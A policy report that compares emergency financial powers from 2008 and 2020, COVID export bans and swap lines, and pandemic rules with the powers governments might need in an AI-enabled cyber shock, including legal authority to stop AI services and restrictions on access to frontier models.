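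Better models may soon do much of the checking, but installation will be harder to automate. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that they fixed, while organisations take about 87 days to install a patch for a flaw under attack. If AI could write patches instantly, the total would fall only from about 101 days to 87. Before installing an update on medical devices, a hospital may need to test it, find a time when the devices can be out of use and get the manufacturer's approval. AI can help with the testing, but somebody still has to decide whether the risk of the update breaking a scanner is smaller than the risk of leaving it unpatched.

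Rushing out patches is also risky, because attackers can study a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure. Suppliers should therefore arrange for rapid installation before they publish a large batch of patches. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since its *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift the company's support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the repaired software.

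Governments could apply some of the methods of Operation Warp Speed here. They could pay maintainers and independent reviewers before a crisis, reserve computing power for them, and reward completed repairs instead of raw reports. They could also ask hospitals and power companies to agree on emergency installation procedures in advance, as South Korea did with its laboratories. Governments would be wise to pay for defensive tools built on several different models. If every defender uses the same model, they will all share its blind spots, and none will have a working tool if it fails.

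Time is limited because attackers will eventually obtain similar models. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. On that estimate, a head start that began in April 2026 would end between August and November. The median organisation would take almost three of those months to install one patch.

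## Emergency powers and public money in 2008 and after

A government in a crisis needs legal authority as well as supplies, and often public money. In 2008, American officials could lend almost any amount, but they were often unsure what the law allowed. They stretched old statutes to cover problems their drafters had not foreseen, and asked Congress for a new law only after Lehman Brothers had failed.

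### How a promise can stop a bank run

Suppose 100 depositors have each put 1 into a bank. The bank has lent the money out, and its loans will be worth 100 if it holds them until borrowers repay, but only 60 if it has to sell them today. Any depositor can ask for 1 back at any time.

If 30 of the 100 depositors leave, the bank has to sell half its loans to pay them. The other half will eventually bring in 50, so the 70 depositors who stayed will get about 0.71 each. If 60 leave, the bank has to sell everything and the last 40 get nothing. A depositor who stays gets 1 at best and often less, so each does best to leave before the others, although everyone would have been repaid if they had all stayed.

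Real depositors usually have some reason to wait, such as interest. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) describes a bank whose 100 depositors can take 1.28 early or wait. If only the 25 who need cash early withdraw, the other 75 get 1.813 each. Those 75 do best to wait if they expect fewer than about 56 withdrawals in total, and to run if they expect more. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. A false newspaper story can therefore start a run even among people who know it is false, because they expect others to act on it.

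Suppose the government promises that every depositor in the simpler bank will get 1 whatever happens. Nobody gains by withdrawing early, so the bank can hold its loans until they are worth 100, and the government pays nothing. Deposit insurance should in theory never have to pay out, according to the Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022).

But depositors have to believe the promise. If they all ran anyway, the loans would fetch 60 and the government would owe 40. Diamond argues that governments have an advantage over private insurers because they can tax. A private insurer would have to keep a large reserve idle or risk failing in the same panic.

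A guarantee costs money if the bank has made bad loans. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100, but its loans are worth only 80 even if it holds them. The guarantee still stops the run, but the government eventually has to pay 20. This bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. An announcement is likely to be enough to save a bank that is only illiquid, meaning sound but short of cash, but rescuing an insolvent one takes actual money, according to Social Science Space's *What Can This Year's Nobel Prize Winners in Economics Teach Us About* (2022). In a crisis, officials may be unable to tell the two apart, because the value of the loans depends partly on whether the panic ends.

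### The rescues of 2008

On 13 March 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns told the Federal Reserve that it would run out of cash the next day. Investment banks could not normally borrow from the Federal Reserve, so officials turned to section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress had added in 1932. The Federal Reserve had not used it to lend to any firm other than a bank since 1936, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*. The section allowed loans to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five of the central bank's governors agreed and the borrower could not get credit elsewhere. The borrower also had to provide satisfactory collateral, meaning assets the lender can keep if the borrower does not repay.

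The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent Bear Stearns $12.9 billion on 14 March, against assets valued at $13.8 billion. The loan did not end the run, and Weinberg recounts in *Support for Specific Institutions* that pressure on the firm grew that day and over the weekend, until it agreed to merge with JPMorgan Chase. To help the merger, the New York Fed took on about $30 billion of hard-to-sell assets. Section 13(3) allowed it to lend but not to buy, so it created a company called Maiden Lane and lent it about $29 billion to buy the assets. JPMorgan lent Maiden Lane roughly another $1 billion and would bear the first losses.

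Lehman Brothers ran out of cash in September 2008. Officials brought the heads of large financial firms together over the weekend of the 13th and 14th to arrange a private rescue. Barclays almost bought Lehman, but British regulators would not approve the purchase without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two. The Federal Reserve did not lend to the parent company, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

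On Tuesday, the Federal Reserve used section 13(3) again, to offer the insurer AIG a loan of up to $85 billion. An unregulated AIG subsidiary had insured other firms against losses on mortgage-related debt, and those firms were demanding collateral that AIG could not provide. In return, the Treasury took 79.9 percent of AIG's shares.

A run then began on money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and aim to keep each share worth $1. One, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, and on 16 September it reported that its shares were worth 97 cents. Investors withdrew $439 billion from money market funds between 10 September and 1 October, including from funds considered safer, according to New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study of the government's response.

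No law provided for insuring money market funds, so the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which dated from the Gold Reserve Act of 1934 and had mostly been used to steady exchange rates and lend to foreign governments. In *Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds*, issued on 19 September 2008, the Treasury argued that supporting the funds would promote international financial stability, as the Act required. President Bush approved up to $50 billion in a one-sentence memorandum.

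That sum was about 1.4 percent of the $3.5 trillion that investors held in money market funds. The officials who designed the guarantee thought it was enough because they were fighting a panic and expected few real losses. They covered only money that was already in the funds on 19 September, so that depositors would not empty their bank accounts to get the guarantee. *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (U.S. Treasury Department, 2009) reports that the Treasury never paid a claim and collected about $1.2 billion in fees. This is close to what the theory predicts, but the guarantee may not fully explain the result. On the day the Treasury announced it, the Federal Reserve also announced loans to banks that bought assets from the funds, and those loans reached $152 billion within two weeks.

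The Treasury also asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets from banks, through what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Opponents in both parties called it a "blank check" for the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, according to EBSCO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)*. The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008) reported that more than two-thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats voted against it. The Dow Jones share index fell about 7 percent that day.

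Congressional leaders then added more oversight, limits on executives' pay and some tax cuts. They also released the money in stages, with the last $350 billion subject to review by Congress. The Senate passed the new version 74 to 25 and the House 263 to 171, according to *New Legislation Authorizing the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) Becomes Law* (Galano, 2008). President Bush signed it on 3 October.

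Within two weeks, Paulson had switched from buying troubled assets at auction to buying shares in banks. The auctions were taking too long to design, and buying shares was also a better use of the money. Suppose a bank owes 95 and its assets have fallen to 94. If the government pays a fair price of 10 for some of its bad assets, the bank has 10 in cash in their place, but its assets still total 94 and it is still insolvent. If the government pays 10 for new shares, the bank has 104 and owes 95. Buying assets would make the bank solvent only if the government overpaid for them.

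The law allowed this change because it defined "troubled assets" to include any financial instrument that the Treasury Secretary thought he had to buy to keep markets stable. The Treasury bought more than $200 billion of shares in hundreds of institutions. The Congressional Budget Office's *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2024) estimates that TARP cost $31 billion in the end, mostly because of help for homeowners, while its support for financial institutions made a net gain.

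### Whether the Federal Reserve could have saved Lehman

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission two years later that officials could have saved Lehman only by breaking the law, because the firm had too little collateral for the loan it needed. The economist Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016) that the Federal Reserve did have the authority to rescue Lehman, and that doubts about its authority were not why it let the firm fail.

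Ball starts with the worst possible run on Lehman. On realistic valuations, Lehman had about $570 billion of assets and owed about the same amount. But $115 billion of its debt was not due for at least a year, so Lehman could have needed at most $455 billion at once, and it would have had $570 billion of assets to pledge as collateral. Ball estimates that Lehman would have needed only about $88 billion to keep operating for weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Federal Reserve already accepted as collateral under a lending programme for large securities dealers, which had opened in March.

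Under that programme, officials refused to lend to Lehman's London subsidiary and let its New York subsidiary pledge only assets that had been on its books the previous Friday. A week later, they let the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch borrow. Ball found that the records from before the bankruptcy contained extensive analysis of how to help Lehman, little discussion of its collateral and no discussion of legal limits under section 13(3). Bernanke told Congress on 23 September that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He first mentioned a lack of collateral two weeks later. When the Commission asked him how large the shortfall was in dollars, he did not answer.

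Ball's worst case leaves less room for error than it seems to. If the assets had been worth a fifth less than he assumes, the margin would have disappeared. Officials had only a weekend to value them while prices were falling. His smaller estimate is more robust, since $131 billion of collateral could have lost about a third of its value and still covered $88 billion. Ball acknowledges that nobody knows whether Lehman would have survived in the long run.

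Ball's evidence about motives is harder to answer. A day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve accepted shares in AIG's private insurance companies as collateral, though their value was highly uncertain. Ball also concludes that Paulson made the main decision about Lehman, although he had no legal authority over the Federal Reserve's loans. Paulson had faced severe criticism over Bear Stearns, and said that he couldn't be "Mr. Bailout". If Ball is right, clearer powers would not have saved Lehman, because officials were unwilling to use the powers they already had. But a clearer law would have made it harder for them to blame a lack of legal authority afterwards.

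### The stress tests of 2009

By early 2009, the government had bought shares in hundreds of banks, but investors still could not tell which banks faced large losses. Regulators therefore ran a stress test on the 19 largest. They used the same economic assumptions to estimate how much each bank would lose over two years if the recession became worse than expected. On 7 May they published the results, bank by bank and for each type of loan. The 19 banks could lose about $600 billion in total, and ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital.

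This was bad news, but it reassured investors. Lenders who suspect that a few large banks are insolvent, but do not know which, may refuse to lend to any. The results gave investors a figure for each bank, with enough detail to check it against their own estimates. The Treasury had also promised to provide any capital that the banks could not raise themselves, so regulators could report a shortfall without causing the bank to fail. Nine of the ten banks then covered their shortfalls without more public money. Bank of America, which had the largest shortfall, also dropped a planned government guarantee on $118 billion of its assets, as Weinberg recounts.

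European regulators passed Ireland's two largest banks in stress tests published in July 2010. Four months later, losses in the banking system forced Ireland to seek an international rescue. Publishing results does little good if the tests are too easy or no money is available for the banks that fail them.

The American tests were not very severe either. Their pessimistic scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9 percent in 2009, below the actual figure of 9.3 percent. The tests probably sped up the banks' recovery, but they did not start it. Share prices had already been rising for two months when the results came out, and the Federal Reserve was buying mortgage securities on a huge scale.

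### The moral hazard objection

Critics of rescues worry about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when somebody else will bear the losses. Suppose a bank's owners have $2 of their own money at stake and can make a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing $10. The bet gains nothing on average, but it is worth an average of $4 to the owners, who either gain $10 or lose only $2. If the bet fails, other people lose the remaining $8. Creditors who might lose their money would object or withdraw it, but they have no reason to pay attention if the government has guaranteed it. This is why deposit insurance can encourage excessive risks, as Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains.

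Governments normally supervise the banks they insure, partly to limit this problem. But the Federal Reserve did not supervise Bear Stearns or AIG, so both got a public backstop without having followed the rules that usually come with one.

Defenders of the rescues reply that a government can protect a firm's creditors while making its owners pay. AIG's shareholders lost most of their company. A money market fund could claim on the Treasury's guarantee only if it closed down, which gave the company that managed it a strong reason to cover small losses itself. Defenders also doubt that governments can keep a promise never to rescue anyone. Officials let Lehman fail on a Monday and rescued AIG the next day, after seeing some of the consequences. If rescues are likely anyway, it is better to regulate the firms that might need them and to charge those firms in advance.

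These replies make a convincing case for some backstop, but a less convincing one for how the government priced it in 2008. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the rescues for Congress, found that the government charged less for its guarantees than a private company would have. The Federal Reserve made more than $30 billion on its loans under section 13(3), but this doesn't show that the terms were fair, because taxpayers took a large risk that happened to pay off.

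### How Congress narrowed the powers and reopened them

Congress began to restrict these powers during the crisis. The law that created TARP also barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act limited section 13(3) to programmes with "broad-based eligibility", required the Treasury Secretary's approval and banned loans meant to save a failing firm. A loan like the one to AIG would now be illegal under these limits. The Federal Reserve's 2015 rule requires each programme to have at least five eligible borrowers.

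Congress also created a substitute for such rescues, the orderly liquidation authority, which lets the government take over a failing financial firm and wind it down gradually, as it already did with ordinary banks. Bernanke accepted that this made loans to individual firms unnecessary. Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, thought the limits were still too weak, and the House twice passed bills to tighten them. Janet Yellen, Bernanke's successor, replied that those bills would essentially remove the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis.

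When COVID-19 reached the United States, officials needed many of the old powers again. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve reopened four of its lending programmes from 2008 and created two new ones to buy companies' bonds. Congress provided at least $454 billion to cover possible losses and temporarily lifted the ban on guaranteeing money market funds, though the Treasury did not need to use that power. The bond programmes could have bought up to $750 billion of debt, but companies could borrow from private investors again soon after the announcement, and the Federal Reserve bought only about $14 billion. In December, Congress took back most of the unused money and restricted officials from reopening several of the programmes.

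Congress had acted within weeks in 2020, but the next run left no time for legislation. Silicon Valley Bank in California had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018. More than 90 percent of the bank's deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

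Two days later, regulators also closed Signature Bank in New York and announced that all depositors at both banks would get their money. They relied on a 1991 law that allows unlimited protection if an ordinary bank closure would threaten the financial system. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer must recommend this by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the president. Shareholders got no protection. Later that year, the deposit insurer estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits had cost about $16 billion, which it charged to other banks.

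The Federal Reserve also used section 13(3) to offer loans to any eligible bank, with $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses. It valued government-backed bonds at face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond worth only $80 on the market. Banks could therefore pay depositors without selling bonds at a loss. The programme complied with the Dodd-Frank Act because it was open to many banks.

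A week later, Switzerland had to improvise to save Credit Suisse. The government issued an emergency decree that let the rival bank UBS buy it without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The need for a shareholder vote had stopped Barclays from buying Lehman. The Swiss regulator also cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, but in October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked the legal authority to do so. Improvised powers can work in time and still leave courts to decide years later who should have borne the losses.

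### Who could stop an AI service

In an AI shock, a government might need to order a company to withdraw a model, block some of its functions or cut off certain users. Only some of the major powers have a law for this.

| Jurisdiction | Power to restrict or stop an AI service | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal law; the president has emergency powers over foreign transactions and, in war or under threat of war, over communications facilities | Doubtful whether these cover an AI service run by an American company |
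| European Union | Under the AI Act, the Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model; national authorities can order the withdrawal of risky AI systems | The procedures were written for product safety and may take weeks or longer |
| United Kingdom | No AI law of this kind; under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations | Measures must be necessary and proportionate, and lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days |
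| China | Regulators can suspend generative AI services that seriously break the rules; the government can restrict network communications during major security incidents | Few independent checks |

The American gap resembles the one before Bear Stearns collapsed. Officials would probably search old statutes for a power that fits, and courts may not accept the result. In 2020, the Trump administration tried to use the president's powers over foreign transactions to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, and federal judges blocked both orders. An American AI company would have an even stronger case against such an order, since those powers depend on a foreign threat.

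On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so nobody can use it to force a company to stop a service. Companies may well cooperate if officials call them in an emergency, but Lehman's last weekend showed the weakness of relying on cooperation. The other banks were willing to talk and still did not save Lehman.

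Europe's formal powers are stronger. The Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and it can fine a developer that ignores its demands up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a fast-moving harm, the Commission would probably have to ask the developer to act immediately and complete its own formal steps later.

China has the most detailed system. Developers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes official guidelines that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and suggest responses for each stage of an emergency. Chinese officials would have little trouble stopping a domestic service quickly, but the guidelines mostly cover what the provider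 should do.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on the conditions that would trigger emergency decisions about AI, and to give AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. They also call for technical tools such as shutdown protocols. Otherwise, a company under a lawful order to stop one dangerous function may not know how to do so without also cutting off hospitals. An order to a developer also cannot stop copies of an open-weight model that other people already run.

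### What money can and cannot do

The best rescues of 2008 and 2020 worked because the state could immediately create almost any amount of the money that frightened people wanted. The Federal Reserve can create dollars electronically, and its promise to supply them can also slow or stop a run, because depositors who believe it have less reason to withdraw. But a central bank can create only its own currency. In 2008, Iceland's banks owed far more in foreign currencies than the country could repay, and its central bank could not create euros. Central banks can borrow foreign currency through swap lines, but only if another central bank agrees.

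Governments cannot create patches or expertise in this way. Public confidence in a government's promise does not fix a software flaw or stop a worm from spreading. If a worm hits more hospitals than the available incident responders can help, offering them ten times the usual fee may persuade them to work longer hours or leave other clients, but it will not produce more responders that week. The money would have been far more useful two years earlier, when it could have trained more people.

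Money can still limit the economic damage. After a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers. The loan could keep a small parts maker in business, but engineers still had to restore Jaguar Land Rover's systems. The guarantee raised the moral hazard problem again, because the company reportedly had no insurance against such an attack. A government could reduce the problem by helping only firms that had met a basic security standard beforehand.

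Public money is best suited to rapid job losses, because people who have lost their wages mainly need income. It would also help in a bank run set off by an AI-enabled attack or a wave of convincing fake news. But a deposit guarantee would not stop depositors from leaving if the attack had damaged the bank's records and nobody could tell what it owed them.

Stress tests may be easier to adapt. Regulators could test whether large banks and hospitals can keep operating for a week without their main AI supplier, using the same scenario for all, and publish the results. The lesson of 2009 is that regulators should arrange a remedy beforehand, such as reserved computing power or technical help. As with incident reports, they might at first have to publish only whether each hospital passed, and withhold the details until it had fixed its weaknesses.

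### The case against broad standing powers

A government that can switch off an AI service can also use that power against its critics. Many people use these services to write, translate and look for news, so officials could restrict political speech by shutting one down shortly before an election and calling it a security measure. China's government cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009. Emergency powers can also last much longer than the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and the United States has renewed it every year since. Civil libertarians therefore prefer that governments ask the legislature for powers when they need them, as the Treasury did with TARP.

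The weakness of this argument is that officials without a suitable law may not wait for one. In 2008 they found authority in statutes from 1932 and 1934, and the Congressional Oversight Panel complained that the Treasury had never published a legal analysis of its guarantee of money market funds. A narrow law written in advance can include limits that officials would be unlikely to impose on themselves in a hurry. It could require evidence of serious and imminent harm, confine each order to a particular service or function, and make the order expire within days unless a judge or the legislature extended it. It could also require officials to publish their reasons and allow companies to claim compensation for an unjustified order. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act already contains some of these limits, including a maximum of 30 days for each set of regulations.

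Civil-liberties objections are therefore much stronger against broad, open-ended powers than against short, specific ones. Expiry dates can work. The Treasury extended its money market guarantee twice but ended it after exactly one year, as the program's rules required. Defining what triggers the powers is harder, because a definition precise enough to restrain officials may also exclude an emergency nobody foresaw. Legislators could prepare for such an emergency by arranging to meet and vote within a day or two, instead of giving officials a vague power that covers everything.

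## Swap lines, export bans and cooperation across borders

A government's emergency powers mostly stop at its border. It depends on other governments to lend it money, sell it goods or share information when it cannot meet its needs at home. In 2008, the Federal Reserve lent foreign central banks hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2020 and 2021, dozens of governments blocked exports of masks, medicines or vaccines.

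### How a swap line works

Before 2008, many European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy American mortgage securities and other long-term assets. When lenders stopped renewing those loans, the banks needed dollars immediately, but the European Central Bank (ECB) could create only euros. A swap line let it obtain dollars from the Federal Reserve. Suppose the exchange rate is $1.25 to the euro:

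1. The Federal Reserve gives the ECB $10 billion, and the ECB gives the Federal Reserve €8 billion.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area for 84 days and takes collateral from them.
3. The banks repay the ECB with interest.
4. The ECB returns the $10 billion and gets its €8 billion back, whatever the exchange rate is by then. It also pays the Federal Reserve interest, which at 2 percent a year would come to about $47 million.

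Because both sides agree on the final exchange rate at the start, neither gains or loses if the euro moves. If a European bank fails to repay, the ECB bears the loss and still owes the Federal Reserve the dollars. The Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* explains that the Federal Reserve is not a party to the ECB's loans to those banks. The Federal Reserve's risk is that the ECB might not repay. If that happened after the euro had fallen to $1.00, the Federal Reserve would be left with €8 billion worth $8 billion, a loss of $2 billion. Foreign central banks repaid every swap from the 2008 crisis in full.

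Lending through the swap lines peaked at $583 billion in December 2008. In 2020 it rose from almost nothing on 18 March to $449 billion on 27 May, according to Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*. The Federal Reserve could act so quickly partly because it had kept permanent lines with five central banks. It also reopened temporary lines with nine others, all partners in 2008.

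The Federal Reserve opened the first swap lines of the 2008 crisis in December 2007, with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. By the end of October 2008 it had added the central banks of Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, making 14 in all.

The lines with Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, each for up to $30 billion, were a bigger step, because emerging economies short of foreign currency would normally turn to the IMF. According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting, policymakers discussed how the four lines would fit with a lending facility the IMF was planning. The Federal Reserve (2008) said the lines were meant to ease dollar shortages in "fundamentally sound and well managed economies". Mexico already had reserves and wanted the line largely to reassure investors. Brazil and Singapore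 never used theirs.

The book chapter *This Time Is Different?* emphasises that the lending was selective. Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, Indonesia and Peru asked for swap lines in 2008 and did not get them. Iceland's banks had grown to roughly ten times the size of its economy, so a swap large enough to save them would have been very risky for the lender. Iceland instead borrowed $2.1 billion from the IMF that November and restricted the movement of money out of the country until 2017.

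### Masks and vaccines

By 23 April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or limited exports because of COVID-19, according to the World Trade Organization's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Most of the measures covered masks, gloves and other protective equipment, but some also covered medicines, ventilators or food. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow temporary restrictions to relieve critical shortages. The WTO warned, however, that secrecy about these restrictions and a failure to cooperate could undermine efforts to slow the disease, according to a news report republished by the World Economic Forum (2020).

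Some of the first export bans affected close allies. In early March 2020, Germany banned most exports of protective equipment and France requisitioned masks, while Italy was asking its EU partners for help. From 15 March until late May, the EU required permission for exports of protective equipment to countries outside the bloc. It also pressed its members to stop blocking sales to each other.

The EU introduced a second scheme, for vaccines, in January 2021, after AstraZeneca told it to expect far fewer doses than planned. Companies that had sold doses to the EU in advance needed permission to export vaccines. Italy used the rules in March to stop 250,000 AstraZeneca doses from going to Australia. This was the only refusal before the scheme ended that December.

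India's restrictions did far more damage. COVAX was an international programme that bought vaccines and distributed them, including to countries too poor to compete for them. Its largest early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections rose sharply in India, the government halted most vaccine exports. Exports to COVAX did not resume until November.

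UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, delivered the doses for COVAX. In mid-May 2021 it reported that COVAX was about to deliver its 65 millionth dose, when it should have reached at least 170 million. India's export halt had cut off 140 million doses that COVAX expected by the end of that month, more than enough to explain the shortfall. COVAX had planned to deliver two billion doses that year but delivered slightly under one billion. Rich countries also contributed by reserving most of the early supply from other manufacturers, which left COVAX heavily dependent on a single producer.

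### Why dollars crossed borders more easily

When the Federal Reserve lends the ECB $10 billion, it creates the money, so no American borrower has to go without. It has to watch the effect on interest rates and inflation, but this is less of a concern in a panic, when people want to hold far more dollars than usual. The lending also protected American markets, because European banks might otherwise have sold American securities at any price they could get, or bid up the interest rates that American companies also had to pay. The Federal Reserve earned interest on the loans as well.

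A government that exported a million masks in March 2020 had a million fewer for its own nurses, at least until factories expanded. Exporting them might have saved more lives, since masks do more good in an overwhelmed hospital than in a warehouse. But voters at home would have blamed the government if their own hospitals had run out.

This explanation fits the vaccine donations well. In June 2021, the G7 countries promised to donate 870 million doses over the following year. By then most of them had ordered more than they needed, so another dose was worth less to them than it had been in January. Many donations arrived close to their expiry dates, which was the main reason poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses offered through COVAX in December 2021 alone.

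The refused swap requests show that a central bank able to create money may still choose not to lend it. Lending to Indonesia or Peru would have taken few of the Federal Reserve's resources. Its officials considered whether an economy was large enough to matter to the financial system, whether it was well run and whether a swap line was the right kind of help. New Zealand got a line even though its troubles were very unlikely to endanger American markets. The lender's confidence that a borrower will repay probably matters too, as does its own exposure to the crisis.

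Collateral can partly replace that confidence. From April 2020, the Federal Reserve let foreign central banks obtain dollars by temporarily handing over US government bonds. Indonesia, which had been unable to get a swap line in 2008, arranged to borrow up to $60 billion this way. But the arrangement helps only countries that already own enough of these bonds, and Iceland could not have borrowed much through it in 2008.

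Scarcity made vaccine export bans tempting, but governments resisted when they had something to lose from retaliation or did not yet feel the shortage themselves. The EU was short of vaccine in early 2021 but still allowed almost every shipment, and by October its factories had exported more than a billion doses. One reason was that the factories needed foreign ingredients. The Pfizer vaccine made in Belgium, for example, depended on fatty molecules from a supplier in England, so if Britain had retaliated against a ban, the EU could have ended up with fewer doses. India also exported about 66 million doses while its own epidemic seemed to be under control, before it halted exports.

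### New health rules after COVID-19

The International Health Regulations are the main binding rules on how countries warn each other about outbreaks. They require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. In June 2024, WHO's member states agreed amendments that came into force in September 2025. The amendments create a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and require each country to name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules. They also set up a committee to help countries comply and a mechanism to find money for poorer countries. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO the following January.

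A country can warn others without using up its own supplies, but it may still suffer for doing so. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa reported the new Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days the United States, Britain and the EU had restricted travel from southern Africa. This gives the next country that finds a dangerous variant a reason to hesitate before reporting it. Under the International Health Regulations, governments are not supposed to restrict travel more than necessary, but nobody can fine a government that does.

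Virus samples raise a similar problem. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO, after learning that a company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Laboratories abroad needed the samples to track the virus. Indonesia had little reason to give them away, and withholding them was its only source of bargaining power.

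The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly (WHO's governing body) adopted on 20 May 2025, tries to make pathogen sharing a fair exchange. Countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their output of pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to need.

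The agreement left the details to an annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly has adopted that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. Negotiators had until the May 2026 Assembly to finish. Many developing countries wanted manufacturers to accept binding contracts before using the shared data. Several richer countries with large drug industries wanted more open access and fewer fixed obligations, fearing that strict terms would slow research or discourage companies from taking part.

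Countries have good reason to bargain before a pandemic, when none of them knows where the next virus will appear. But a promise to supply WHO with 20 percent of doses is hardest to keep during a shortage. India's halt on exports stopped doses that COVAX had already ordered, and a government could also block doses promised to WHO. Spreading the contracts over factories in several countries would limit the damage from any one ban.

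### What countries could share in an AI shock

Warnings and patches should be the easiest help to share in an AI shock. A country that tells its neighbours how an AI-assisted worm works still has the information, and a software company can send the same patch to every customer. The sender often benefits too, because the worm can't spread back from computers abroad that have been patched. The main obstacles are secrecy and embarrassment, since a warning may reveal an unrepaired flaw, an intelligence source or a developer's failure to control its own agents.

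Expert teams are more like masks, because specialists who fly abroad to restore a hospital network cannot help at home that week. Their government may refuse to send them while the same attack is spreading. The EU has started to pay for some of this help in advance, through a reserve of private incident responders that member states can call on. The reserve should work well if one or two countries are hit, but it could run short if every member state needs it at once.

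Computing power is scarce in an emergency, and governments treat it as strategic. In November 2026, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The companies had used them to train AI models, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump has said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, allies would have less computing power at home and depend more on American permission in a crisis.

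### Allies and restricted models

Access to a restricted AI model is not quite like either dollars or masks. A developer can let a British hospital use a model without taking it away from an American one, if there is enough computing power for both. But countries may be refused access even when there is enough computing power for everyone, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and because governments want to keep any advantage over their rivals.

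Anthropic's early releases of its Mythos models gave America's allies unequal access. When the company limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model, while European authorities knew very little about it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later the EU still had no access, and Schaefer (2026) warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that this could leave Europe more exposed to AI-powered attacks.

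On 12 June, the US government restricted access much more sharply, citing national security as it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order gave no specific reasons. The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the workaround minor. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not easily sort its users by nationality.

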